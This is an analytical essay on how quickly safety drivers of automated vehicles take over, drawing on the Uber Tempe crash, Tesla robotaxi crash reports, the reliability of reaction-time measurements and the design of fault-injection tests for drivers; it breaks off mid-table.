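Under California's old reporting rules, which timed drivers from the alert, the driver's takeover time would have been 0.18 s. That is far below the state's average of about 0.84 s, even though she acted much too late. It is also too short for a response to a sound, so she was almost certainly reacting to what she saw when she looked up.

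### How much of the delay came from not looking

Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the SUV towards a colleague who stood near the crash site in dark clothes, holding a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet (194 m). This was easier than the driver's task because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB more cautiously assumed that an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg until the SUV left the bend, when it was 3.9 s and about 243 feet (74 m) from the impact.

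The board calculated that the driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 s of leaving the bend. It appears to have subtracted the 2.1 s needed to stop from the time to impact. This understates the time available, because a car takes longer to reach the same point when it is braking. At the 0.92 g that police measured on that road, the SUV needed about 20 m to stop, and it was 20 m from the impact point about 1.1 s before the collision. The driver therefore had about 2.8 s after the end of the bend to start braking, minus a fraction of a second for the brakes to build up force.

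The driver steered 3.88 s after the end of the bend. She was looking down for about 2.9 s of that time and responded about 1 s after looking up. Marc Green gives 1.5 s as the typical time to brake for a surprise, so her response after looking up was not slow. If she had been watching the road and braked after the same 1 s, her safety margin would have been about 1.8 s.

That calculation assumes she would have recognised the danger at once. Some of the ordinary drivers in the track experiments described earlier saw an obstacle but waited too long for the car to deal with it. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had one early clue, which was that the SUV was not slowing down when it left the bend. Gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² from 45 mph takes about 80 m, so a system that had recognised the pedestrian would already have been braking by then.

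Other things could have encouraged the driver to wait. The SUV slowed slightly in the last 1.5 s for a planned right turn, which a driver could have mistaken for a response to the pedestrian. Uber also expected its drivers to take over in an emergency only if a collision was truly imminent, not if the system had merely misjudged the situation, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. A driver needs time to distinguish between these two situations.

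Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the driver took control 3 s later. This was slow by Californian standards but caused no harm. An alarm brings a distracted driver's attention back to the car, so a company that tested her only with alarms, or only while she was watching the road, would not have found out how often she looked away.

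The safety driver spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the SUV was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 s, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 s.

The glance data allow a rough estimate of how often she was unable to respond in time. If a hazard has the same 2.8 s budget and a driver needs 1 s to respond, she has to look up within 1.8 s of its appearance. She will look up too late if it appears at the start of a 3 s glance, but can still respond if it appears halfway through. Counting only the seven long glances, there were at least 14 s in the last three minutes, or about 8% of the time, when she would have responded too late to such a hazard, even though she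 might have passed every reaction test while alert.

### The driver's record and the missing second person

Little in the driver's record suggested a problem. She had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. She had four traffic violations in ten years, the latest for speeding in 2016. Uber's training also covered jaywalking pedestrians, the situation she faced, using motorised dummies that crossed a closed course.

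Video from the camera facing her would have revealed the problem, but NTSB investigators found no sign that Uber had reviewed any of her recordings before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Supervisors usually checked video only after someone reported a possible violation, so the true number was probably higher.

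Uber had also removed the second person from its test vehicles about five months before the crash. That person had sat beside the driver, followed the vehicle's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave the second person's work to the driver, which allowed it to run more vehicles. The board concluded that the change increased the driver's workload and removed a safeguard.

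A second employee might have noticed Herzberg, but that role also involved looking at a laptop. Giving a spoken warning and responding to it would also take time. When a hazard develops in two or three seconds, a colleague may help most by discouraging the driver from watching television. The size of either benefit cannot be estimated from this crash, and the board did not compare the reaction times of drivers with and without a colleague.

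The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

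The board called the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing fits that explanation better than it fits the vigilance decrement. Her account began streaming a television show at 9:16 p.m., shortly before she reached the public road, so her attention did not fade during the trip. She may have learned to trust the system during the 73 earlier trips, but she could also have broken the phone rule for reasons unrelated to trust. An analysis of her glances on those trips could help distinguish the two explanations, but nobody has published one.

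The Uber SUV also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its warning would have come 2.5 s before impact, leaving the driver about 1.4 s to start braking. The average Californian response to an alert would have been fast enough, but the driver's earlier 3 s response would have been too slow. Volvo's automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

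### The criminal case

The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Prosecutors originally charged her with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least one year. ABC15 reported that under the plea agreement the endangerment charge would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

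Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Someone who looked up one second before the collision could honestly remember it that way. She told the NTSB she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the tablet moments before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time. Without the vehicle's data and video, investigators might have attributed her late response to Uber's note-taking system.

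### Collisions that follow a takeover

Some collisions happen even though the safety driver takes over in time to act. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle. In one of the others, an oncoming vehicle entered the test vehicle's lane, and the safety driver took control, steered away and struck a parked car. The driver may still have prevented a worse crash, since hitting a parked car is usually less severe than hitting an oncoming one.

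In the Waymo collision described earlier, the safety driver took over as a precaution near a pedestrian, and another car hit the test vehicle from behind. Banerjee and colleagues note that the other driver was legally at fault but attribute a significant share of responsibility to the automated vehicle's poor decisions. They give two possible log entries for the disengagement, one citing a reckless road user and the other an incorrect prediction of behaviour. Neither entry records when the safety driver first saw the problem or whether earlier braking would have been gentler. The safety driver might have reacted late to the car's failure to stop, or early to a pedestrian who was in no danger.

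Reaction time would be misleading in both cases. A fast response can cause a collision if the driver has not had time to check the surroundings, while a slower one might leave no room to stop. To judge the takeover, investigators would need to estimate what would have happened without it, as Google did by replaying takeovers in a simulator.

### Reports from Tesla's robotaxis

Companies in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Tesla withheld its descriptions of robotaxi crashes as confidential business information until May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact such descriptions completely. The released reports cover July 2025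 to March 2026, and all 17 vehicles had a safety monitor on board.

*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the crash descriptions with their report numbers. In eight crashes, another road user made contact with the Tesla, often while it was stopped. In seven, the automated system was driving when the car touched an object or, in one case, a dog. In two, a remote operator was driving. None of the descriptions gives a reaction time or mentions the safety monitor on board steering or braking.

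A monitor who did not take over before a crash did not necessarily miss something, since the occupant of a stopped car can usually do nothing when another vehicle rear-ends it. Crashes in which the system drove into a stationary object are more informative. In three such crashes, the system reversed into an electrical pole at 1 mph, hit a metal chain at the entrance to a car park at 6 mph, and caught a mirror on a parked tow truck at 4 mph.

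At 6 mph a car needs only about half a metre to stop under full braking. A monitor with a brake pedal who recognised the chain from 5 m away would have had about 1.7 s to start braking. But the description does not include the distance at which the chain became visible, and a thin chain is hard to see. The monitor might also have been looking away, or might have seen the chain and expected the car to stop.

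The reports don't specify where in the vehicle the monitor sat. This matters because a monitor in the passenger seat could not steer or brake in the normal way, so their reaction time would not be comparable with a safety driver's. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in the two crashes under remote control.

In both of those crashes, the monitor had asked for help. In July 2025 the car had stopped and would not continue, so a remote operator took control and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. In a third, later crash under remote control, in Houston, the operator steered the car onto a grassy slope and it hit a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

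These takeovers began with the car stopped, so the operators did not have to respond within a second or two, yet they still made mistakes after taking control. Remote operators may see less of the surroundings than a person in the car, and a connection delay would make steering harder, but the reports do not establish whether either problem contributed.

The federal data can also be wrong about who was driving. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla first entered the operator type as remote in the Houston case, although a remote operator had also been driving in the two earlier crashes. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, counted five crashes with a remote operator driving by September 2026. Tesla had not marked a remote operator in two of them, and it reported its automated system as engaged in all five. A researcher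 who relied on these fields without reading the descriptions would misclassify some of the crashes.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which defines the data fields, warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified. NHTSA also says on its crash-reporting page that companies sometimes confused automated driving systems with driver assistance under earlier versions of the order.

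Redaction also continues in reports about driver assistance. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla withheld the reasons in two fatal US crashes in which its cars were stationary in live traffic lanes. Those cars were not robotaxis under test.

Motorhead counted 19 crashes of Tesla robotaxis with safety monitors on board and 24 without them from July 2025 to September 2026. These totals do not show whether the monitors prevented crashes. Determining that would require the miles driven with and without monitors, on similar roads and with similar software, as well as records of successful takeovers, which do not appear in crash reports. California's new failure reports cover only failures that led to a takeover, so they omit those the driver missed. A company would have to combine its takeover logs, crash reports and cabin video to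 estimate how often its safety drivers miss a fault.

### Monitoring attention and limiting fatigue

After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. The NTSB does not give the exact threshold, so the table shows how much time different thresholds would have left the driver to brake. It applies them to the driver's last glance away from the road, which began about 6 s before impact, and assumes that full braking had to start by 1.1 s before impact.

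| Chime after looking away for | Time before impact | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 s | 2.9 s |
| 3 s | 3 s | 1.9 s |
| 4 s | 2 s | 0.9 s |
| 5 s | 1 s | None |

With a threshold of 2 or 3 s, a driver who looked up promptly would probably have had time to see the pedestrian and brake. At 4 s it would have been very close. A shorter threshold gives the driver more time but also triggers more chimes during checks of a mirror or the tablet, and drivers may start to ignore them.

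A limit on the length of single glances also misses frequent short ones. A 3 s threshold would have missed 16 of the driver's 23 glances in the last three minutes. The driver spent 34% of the whole trip looking down, and measuring that share would have revealed the problem long before the crash. In the track experiments, too, attention over the whole drive was more revealing than the last glance. Neither measure would detect a driver who watches the road but waits too long for the system to act.

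Uber also changed its fatigue rules. Before the crash, it allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day and required a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most 4.5 hours. Afterwards, it limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a compulsory break after 2 hours. It also went back to two people per vehicle, with the second now helping to watch the road as well as taking notes.

The limits on hours would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because the driver had been driving for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. The limits could still help other drivers on long night shifts. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the attention camera begin to address Uber's poor oversight, but it did not measure whether the changes made drivers respond sooner.

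In 2022, Waymo published a framework for preventing, monitoring and mitigating fatigue during on-road testing. Combining the three makes sense because a well-rested driver can still become drowsy on a monotonous route. The framework is evidence of what Waymo intends to do, but to show that its procedures work, the company would have to report how often drivers became drowsy or missed faults before and after it introduced them.

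### What safety drivers say about the work

Interviews can reveal what drivers expect from a system, which vehicle data do not record. Vasquez and other Uber safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians while the system was driving. The system could not predict that these pedestrians would cross. The drivers were used to such crossings, even if a complete failure to respond to one was uncommon.

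In 2023, Mengdi Chu and colleagues published a study based on interviews with 26 safety drivers. They described how the drivers coped with defective software and adjusted their view of the system as they worked with it. They also found that the drivers bore risks created by others in the industry and had limited opportunities to develop in the job. Drivers who learn where a system tends to fail can prepare for those places, which should shorten their reaction times there, but the same experience could make them slower to react where the system has always worked.

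The interviews cannot confirm either effect, because people can misjudge their own takeovers, as ordinary drivers did in the Mineta simulator study. Safety drivers may remember takeovers better than ordinary drivers because reporting unusual events is part of their job, but they also have a reason not to mention a lapse that could get them dismissed. Researchers could check each driver's account of a takeover against the cabin video and the vehicle's log.

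## How much drivers differ and how well their past predicts their future

Some safety drivers probably react consistently faster than others, but each driver's reaction time also varies by day and by fault. A driver's past reaction times help predict future ones only if the lasting differences between drivers are large enough to detect amid this variation. In the most detailed experiment on silent faults, ordinary drivers' reaction times varied more from trial to trial than from driver to driver, so a few measurements are of little use for predicting how quickly a particular driver will react.

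### Why an average and a standard deviation are not enough

A driver's true mean is the average reaction time they would have over a very large number of comparable faults. The three invented fleets below have the same average true mean, but drivers' true means vary much more in some fleets than in others.

| Fleet | Standard deviation of drivers' true means | Standard deviation of one driver's responses | Standard deviation of all responses |
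|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 0.54 s | 0.54 s |
| B | 0.20 s | 0.50 s | 0.54 s |
| C | 0.50 s | 0.20 s | 0.54 s |

The last column is the same for all three fleets because variances (squared standard deviations) add up, and 0.20² + 0.50² = 0.29 ≈ 0.54². This total of 0.54 s is close to the 0.53 s for Google's safety drivers in California, whose anonymous reaction times could have come from any of these three kinds of fleet. In fleet A, all drivers are equally fast in the long run, while in fleet C a single test would identify most of the slow drivers. To tell the fleets apart, an analyst needs several responses from each identified driver, to compare the spread of one person's responses with the spread between people.

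The share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between drivers is the reliability of the measurement. Researchers also call it the intraclass correlation. If *B* is the standard deviation of the true means, *W* is the standard deviation of one driver's responses and each driver completes *n* trials, the reliability of a driver's average is

reliability = *B*² / (*B*² + *W*²/*n*)

*Naturalistic assessments across the lifespan* follows the convention that reliability is low below 0.5, moderate from 0.5 to 0.75, and good above 0.75. The next table applies the formula to fleet B.

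| Trials per driver | Reliability | Chance that the slower of two drivers in the test is truly slower | Expected true difference for a driver who tested 0.4 s slower than the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 62% | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 0.39 | 71% | 0.16 s |
| 20 | 0.76 | 84% | 0.30 s |

When two drivers have had only one trial each, their times identify the slower driver only a little more often than chance. This estimate assumes that reaction times are normally distributed and that the faults are comparable. Real takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and one of those can badly distort a record of only a few trials.

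### Regression to the mean

A driver who averages 0.4 s slower than the fleet over four trials is probably somewhat slow and was probably also unlucky. The bad luck is unlikely to repeat, so the driver's next results should be closer to the fleet's average (regression to the mean). The best estimate of the true difference is the measured difference times the reliability, or 0.4 s × 0.39 = 0.16 s. There is still about a one-in-six chance that this driver is actually faster than average.

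Regression to the mean can make useless training look effective. Suppose a company gives 100 drivers from fleet B four trials each and retrains the slowest ten. Those ten will average about 0.55 s slower than the fleet. On four new trials they will average only about 0.2 s slower, even if the training did nothing, so they will seem to have improved by about a third of a second. To measure the real effect, the company could retrain a random half of the slow drivers and compare them with the other half.

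### Lasting differences in experiments

Mole and colleagues gave 20 people 192 short trials each in a simulator and fitted a model with separate terms for each person. Every trial included a silent steering fault, though some were too mild to matter. At each takeover, they measured how much time was left before the car would leave its lane. For a given fault, about 61% of the variation in that time was within individual drivers and 35% was between drivers.

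If these are roughly shares of variance, one trial has a reliability of about 0.36 and four trials about 0.7, well above fleet B's. But the participants were 20 to 32 years old and expected the faults, which occurred under tightly controlled conditions. Safety drivers on public roads meet faults that differ in many ways, which adds variation unrelated to the driver.

The difference between two drivers also depended on the fault. On average, people took 0.64 s longer to react for each extra second the fault left before the car would cross the lane edge, but some slowed down more than others. If two drivers were otherwise the same, but one was a standard deviation above the average in this slowing and the other a standard deviation below, their reaction times would differ by 0.45 s for a fault that leaves 2.2 s and by 0.94 s for one that leaves 4.7 s. A company that tested only severe faults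 might miss drivers who wait too long when a fault is mild.

Each participant came for a single one-hour session, so someone who had slept badly the night before would look like a slow driver. Separating lasting differences between drivers from day-to-day variation requires testing each driver on several days. No published study appears to have done this for takeover time.

The closest evidence comes from *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2024). On each of four visits, 71 ordinary drivers supervised a different partially automated car on real highways. A small motor on the driver's arm vibrated every 3 to 5 s, and the driver pressed a button as soon as possible. Slower responses mean driving is taking up more of the person's attention. Reliability from visit to visit was moderate, at 0.69 for reaction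 time and 0.62 for the share of vibrations drivers answered.

Each drive lasted about 18 minutes, enough for about 270 vibrations. Averaging that many responses removes almost all trial-to-trial noise, so most of the remaining variation must come from differences between visits, including the car, the traffic and the driver's condition. More vibrations on the same day would barely improve the measurement, but averaging four visits would raise its reliability to about 0.90. However, the drivers knew another vibration was seconds away, so their scores may not predict how quickly they would notice a silent fault.

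### Sleep, stress and fatigue

A driver's condition can change a lot from day to day. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) tracked up to 37 people for a week before a simulator test, using wristbands and four short surveys a day.

| Measure | Share of variance between people |
|---|---|
| Heart-rate variability during sleep | 0.82 |
| Stress | 0.39 |
| Mood (negative to positive) | 0.33 |
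| Arousal (calm to alert) | 0.21 |
| Sleep quality | 0.15 |

How well someone usually sleeps therefore does little to predict how they slept last night. Part of the day-to-day variation in the survey answers may be measurement error, since people do not use a five-point scale consistently. The researchers have not yet tested whether any of these measures predicts takeover time.

Fatigue and drowsiness need separate measurements. In their review, Liang and colleagues define drowsiness as a strong inclination to sleep and fatigue as a broader exhaustion, which can also come from long, monotonous monitoring. A safety driver can be fatigued without being sleepy, so a camera that detects drooping eyelids could miss it. The effect of time on task is also hard to judge from a driver's record. Over a session with several faults, practice makes drivers faster while fatigue makes them slower, so a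 steady average reaction time could hide both effects.

### Age, experience and trust

Age is a poor predictor of how well an individual driver takes over control. Some experiments found that younger drivers reacted faster, and others found no difference. In the Mineta simulator study, the oldest group drifted least, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) reports that two large analyses of earlier data found that age explained only a small part of the variation in takeover performance. Results for gender are contradictory.

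Driving experience has more consistent effects. In their review of earlier work, Schnebelen and colleagues report that experienced drivers took about as long to respond as novices did but controlled the car better after a takeover.

Experience of manual driving may not help people react faster when supervising an automated car. Rossi, Gastaldi and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative simulator study of reaction times to yellow traffic light*, first tested 24 students driving manually. Those who drove every day had a median braking time of 1.64 s after the light turned yellow, compared with 2.02 s for the others. In a second experiment, an automated car failed to stop for the light and gave no alert. Daily drivers averaged 3.11 s and the others 3.04 s. The second comparison is weak because only 17 of its 69 responses came from daily drivers. The first has 713 responses, but they came from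 only 24 students, so a few unusually slow ones could account for much of the difference.

Evidence about safety drivers' experience with a system comes only from whole fleets. In another analysis of California's reports, Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi looked for effects of trust and experience on response times. They report correlations of −0.07 for Waymo and 0.30 for Mercedes-Benz, neither statistically significant.

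High trust can affect whether a person responds more than how fast they respond. In Rossi and colleagues' second experiment, 5 of the 33 participants did not intervene in any of the three failures. All five said afterwards that they had trusted the car too much to think they needed to intervene.

### Practice

In the same experiment, participants' responses changed quickly over several silent faults. Only 15 of the 33 braked at the first, but 27 did at the second and 27 at the third.

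| Failure | Participants who braked | Their mean reaction time | Mean of the 14 who braked every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 3.55 s | 3.52 s |
| Second | 27 | 3.16 s | 2.75 s |
| Third | 27 | 2.68 s | 2.55 s |

The last column is the better measure of practice because it follows the same people. Most of their gain came at the second failure, when the surprise of the first was gone. Comparing the two columns shows that the 13 other people who braked at the second failure must have averaged about 3.6 s, or 0.85 s longer than those who braked every time. By the third failure the gap had shrunk to about 0.3 s. People who miss some faults may therefore also be slow to respond to others, at least until they have had practice. With so few participants this is only a hint, but it is a reason to keep misses and reaction times in the same record.

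Practice can speed up takeovers without improving every part of them. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), participants controlled their speed slightly more smoothly over repeated takeovers in virtual reality, but were no steadier in their lane. Schnebelen and colleagues describe a training study by Sahaï and others in which people who practised takeovers regained control faster than those who studied written materials or tutorials, but practice did not improve where they looked. That would be a serious limitation for safety drivers, who have to notice silent faults by looking.

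Practice also makes drivers harder to compare. The difference between a newcomer's first four trials and a veteran's latest four reflects practice as well as ability. The comparison is fairer if both sets come from the same point in training, or if the analyst first adjusts for how much drivers usually improve.

### Predicting an individual's takeover

Researchers have predicted takeovers better from the situation than from the person. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a model that Gold and colleagues built from 753 takeovers in six simulator experiments. The model used the time available, traffic density, lane, number of earlier takeovers and driver's age, and explained 43% of the variance. Its typical error was still 0.81 s, about equal to the average Californian takeover time.

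Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, tested how well personal characteristics predict takeover time. In a simulator, 57 ordinary drivers did a memory task and each received nine takeover requests, with 7 s to respond. Thirteen characteristics, including age, distance driven, self-rated skill and trust, together explained about 1% of the variance in takeover time. The researchers split the takeovers at random into training and test data, so the same driver could appear in both. If anything, this should have made the characteristics look more useful than they are.

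A rating of spare capacity, the difference between how capable drivers felt and how demanding they found the takeover, did better and explained 13%. But drivers gave the rating after each takeover, and someone who had just reacted late might well have called the takeover demanding. To predict reaction times, a company would need a rating from before the fault. Averaging makes the link look much closer than it is for individual takeovers. When the researchers grouped takeovers by spare capacity, the correlation between spare capacity and the groups' average takeover times was −0.98.

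Personal characteristics may still be useful predictors despite the low figure of 1%. In fleet B, even knowing every driver's true mean exactly would explain only 14% of the variance in single responses, because the rest is variation within drivers. A better test would use the characteristics to predict each driver's average over many takeovers.

Schnebelen and colleagues tried to predict which drivers would crash. Their 113 participants read a text while a simulated car drove itself, then received a takeover request and had to avoid an obstacle in fast traffic. Sixty-three succeeded and 50 collided. Of 15 measures of age, experience, attention and mental control, only two differed significantly between the groups, and neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the number of measures tested.

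The researchers then compared all 32,767 possible combinations of the measures. The best combination used five measures, including spatial memory and annual mileage, and classified 70.8% of the drivers correctly. Predicting success for every driver would have been correct 56% of the time. The model incorrectly predicted success for 20 of the 50 drivers who crashed. Unexpectedly, it also predicted a higher chance of crashing for people with better self-control.

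Its accuracy on new drivers would probably be lower, because searching thousands of combinations is likely to turn up one that fits by luck. The researchers shuffled the data 10,000 times to check for this, but only for the five measures they had already selected. A stricter check would be to repeat the whole search on each shuffled set, or to test the finished model on new drivers.

The tests are also unreliable. One test in the battery asks people to steer an object clear of others on a screen. In *The Multiple Object Avoidance (MOA) task measures attention for action*, the scores of 28 people correlated only 0.42 with their scores on a second attempt. Even if such a test measured exactly the ability that makes drivers react quickly, it could explain only 0.42 × 0.14, or about 6%, of the variance in single responses in fleet B.

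A driver's past takeovers may predict their future ones better than any questionnaire, but researchers have little suitable data. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* presents 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers, an average of 45 each. Each driver has a code, so analysts could test whether a person takes over consistently from one drive to the next. They could not calculate reaction times to faults, because the recordings do not mark when a fault began. No public dataset appears to contain repeated, identifiable reaction times from professional safety drivers.

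### Why misses are harder to estimate than averages

Twenty trials are enough for a fairly good estimate of a driver's average. In fleet B, the measured average would usually be within 0.22 s of the true mean. The same 20 trials give very little information about how often the driver misses a fault. If a driver misses a share *p* of faults, the chance of a perfect record over *n* independent trials is

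(1 − *p*)^*n*

A driver who misses 1 fault in 20 has a 36% chance of getting through 20 trials without a miss. Even a driver who misses 14% of faults has about a 5% chance. After 20 perfect trials, a company can therefore be 95% confident only that the driver's miss rate is below about 14%.

The driver would need about 299 trials without a miss to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. A single miss would raise that number to 473. At one unexpected fault a week, 299 trials would take almost six years, and by then both the driver and the automated driving system would have changed. Injecting faults more often would be quicker, but the driver would come to expect them.

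In Mole and colleagues' experiment, the car left the road only nine times in about 3,600 trials, far too few to show which of the 20 drivers were most at risk. The researchers therefore estimated the risk from the spread of the drivers' reactions. For a fault that would take the car out of its lane in 2 s, their model predicts that drivers will respond too late 1.3% of the time on average, with an upper range of 3.8%. Counting misses to tell apart two drivers with those rates would take about 600 trials per driver.

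Estimating misses from reaction times takes much less testing, but it works only if misses are just very slow reactions. It would not have worked for the driver in Tempe, who could react within about a second of looking up but spent a third of the trip looking down.

Pooling drivers is another way to get enough trials. If 30 drivers complete 10 trials each without a miss, the company can be 95% confident that the fleet's average miss rate is below 1%. But one of those drivers could still be dangerous. If 29 drivers never miss a fault and the other misses one in five on average, the fleet has an 11% chance of a perfect record.

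## Injecting faults and adapting them to the driver

Natural failures are usually too rare to show how often a particular driver misses them, so companies also inject faults. A driver's history is a good guide to which faults that driver should practise. Using it to choose the faults in a test of whether the driver is fit to work is a bad idea, because the company can't compare drivers it has tested on different faults.

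### Testing the software or the driver

In June 2022 the truck company Aurora began injecting faults on public highways in Texas to test its software. According to Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022), one of the two operators in the truck cut off the data from a sensor, such as the front laser scanner. The software had to detect the loss, turn on the hazard lights, slow down and stop on the shoulder. The operator took control only afterwards, to merge back onto the highway. Aurora's trucks completed dozens of these tests a day.

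These tests provide no useful reaction times, because the crew started each fault and left the software to handle it. To test the driver, a company has to hide the timing of the fault and keep the software from correcting it. This is more dangerous than testing the software, when an alert driver can step in if the software fails. The company therefore needs another way to stop the vehicle if the driver fails.

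Either test could use the same missing sensor data, so a log of injected faults should record who knew about each one. Without that information, the results would be as hard to interpret as Bosch and GM Cruise's planned disengagements in California.

### Industry guidance

The 2019 guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) introduces injected faults only after drivers have learned how the system normally behaves. AVSC recommends that drivers first watch the system deal with scripted actors on a closed course. Trainers then create situations the system cannot handle, and run it in a degraded state so that drivers learn to recognise the signs. For faults that could injure somebody, trainers can use a simulator. Drivers also get frequent attention exercises at random times to teach them to notice when their attention slips. They have to pass a written test and a closed-course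 assessment before working on public roads.

Driver history matters mainly after this initial training. All drivers periodically repeat exercises such as fault injection, because they rarely use these skills on the road. Drivers may also need remedial training if their skills decline, if they break a rule or if they have been away from testing for a long time. AVSC does not match particular faults to particular drivers, set a pass mark or specify a number of faults. Its firmest rule is that companies should "never" conduct fault-injection evaluations on public roads.

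SAE incorporated AVSC's guidance into its own standard for on-road testing in December 2020. SAE adds that companies should pair novices with experienced testers, who can show them how to react. But the standard does not cover closed-course testing or collecting data on drivers' performance, so it offers little help to a company that wants to test its drivers with injected faults. Both documents still seem to be current. Uber (2025) cites them in its safety guidelines for companies that offer automated vehicles through its app, and lists continuous evaluation with remedial or refresher training among the measures that developers have used.

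In July 2026, SAE International introduced a skill certificate for safety drivers (*Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, 2026). Certified examiners test the drivers, and test facilities can use the certificate when hiring. A standard exam makes it easier to compare drivers from different companies, but it cannot show whether someone will stay attentive through months of uneventful shifts.

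### Company programmes

Safety drivers at General Motors practised taking over on private sites while trainers staged system failures, according to General Motors' *2018 Self-Driving Safety Report*. The company also evaluated its drivers periodically, monitored their licence records and used takeovers on the road to develop new training. The truck developer Embark also injected faults on a test track, gave its drivers a final exam and later checked cabin video at random, according to FreightWaves' *Embark CEO*.

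Before the Tempe crash, Uber used drivers' history mostly for discipline. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes three levels of infraction. Hitting a kerb led to remedial training. Running a red light could also lead to remedial training, or to dismissal after another infraction within 90 days. Uber's policy was to dismiss drivers who used a phone while operating a test vehicle, but in practice it retrained half of those it caught. After the crash, outside auditors recommended proficiency tests and recurrent training.

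In 2021 the certification body TÜV SÜD audited Argo AI's procedures for selecting, training and overseeing its test drivers, according to AVSC. An audit of procedures does not measure how quickly drivers react, and none of these public accounts reports how drivers performed in response to injected faults.

A US patent, *Systems and methods for injecting faults into an autonomy system* (2023), comes closer to adapting faults to the driver. It describes software that injects a fault when certain conditions are met, which can include the driver's hours of experience and past performance with injected faults, the time of day, the weather and nearby objects. In one example, the software deletes a planned stop at a crosswalk when the vehicle has detected no pedestrians nearby, then times how long the safety driver takes to switch off the automation. The patent does not show that any company uses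 this method.

The patent favours tests in uncontrolled traffic, because private test sites are often unavailable and staged situations are crude. AVSC rightly rules out such tests. In the crosswalk example, a pedestrian whom the system had failed to detect would depend for safety on a driver whose reaction was in doubt.

The patent also compares responses to three different faults against the same time limit, and suggests using a range of acceptable reaction times to decide who may work on public roads. But no single limit suits all faults, as the steering example in the first section showed.

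### Why drivers need common faults

In that example, a mild fault (a sideways push of 1 m/s²) leaves a time budget of 1.16 s, and a severe one (2 m/s²) leaves 0.73 s. The table gives invented reaction times for two drivers, measured from the start of the fault to the first steering input.

| | Severe fault: reaction time | Safety margin | Mild fault: reaction time | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
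| Driver A | 0.70 s | +0.03 s | 0.95 s | +0.21 s |
| Driver B | 0.90 s | −0.17 s | 1.05 s | +0.11 s |

Driver A is safer than driver B with both mild and severe faults. But if B struggled in training, the company might afterwards give B only mild faults and A only severe ones. A's average margin would be 0.03 s and B's 0.11 s, so B would look safer. B would also have a perfect record, although a severe fault would take B's car out of its lane.

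Comparing raw reaction times would not solve the problem. It would rank the drivers correctly, but the 0.35 s difference between A's 0.70 s and B's 1.05 s is much larger than their true difference on either fault.

A safety margin accounts for the time that a fault allows, but everyone still has a larger margin on an easy fault than on a hard one. The company can therefore compare A and B fairly only on faults that both have faced under similar conditions. To predict B's response to the severe fault from B's results with the mild one, the company would still need some severe trials from B, because Mole and colleagues found that people differ in how much longer they take when a fault is mild.

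### When history should change the faults

A company may inject faults to train a driver, to judge the driver's fitness, or to estimate how safe the driver and vehicle are together. The table shows how it should choose the faults in each case.

| Purpose | Type | Severity | Timing | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | More of what the driver handles badly | Mild at first, then harder | Unpredictable | Higher for weak or out-of-practice drivers |
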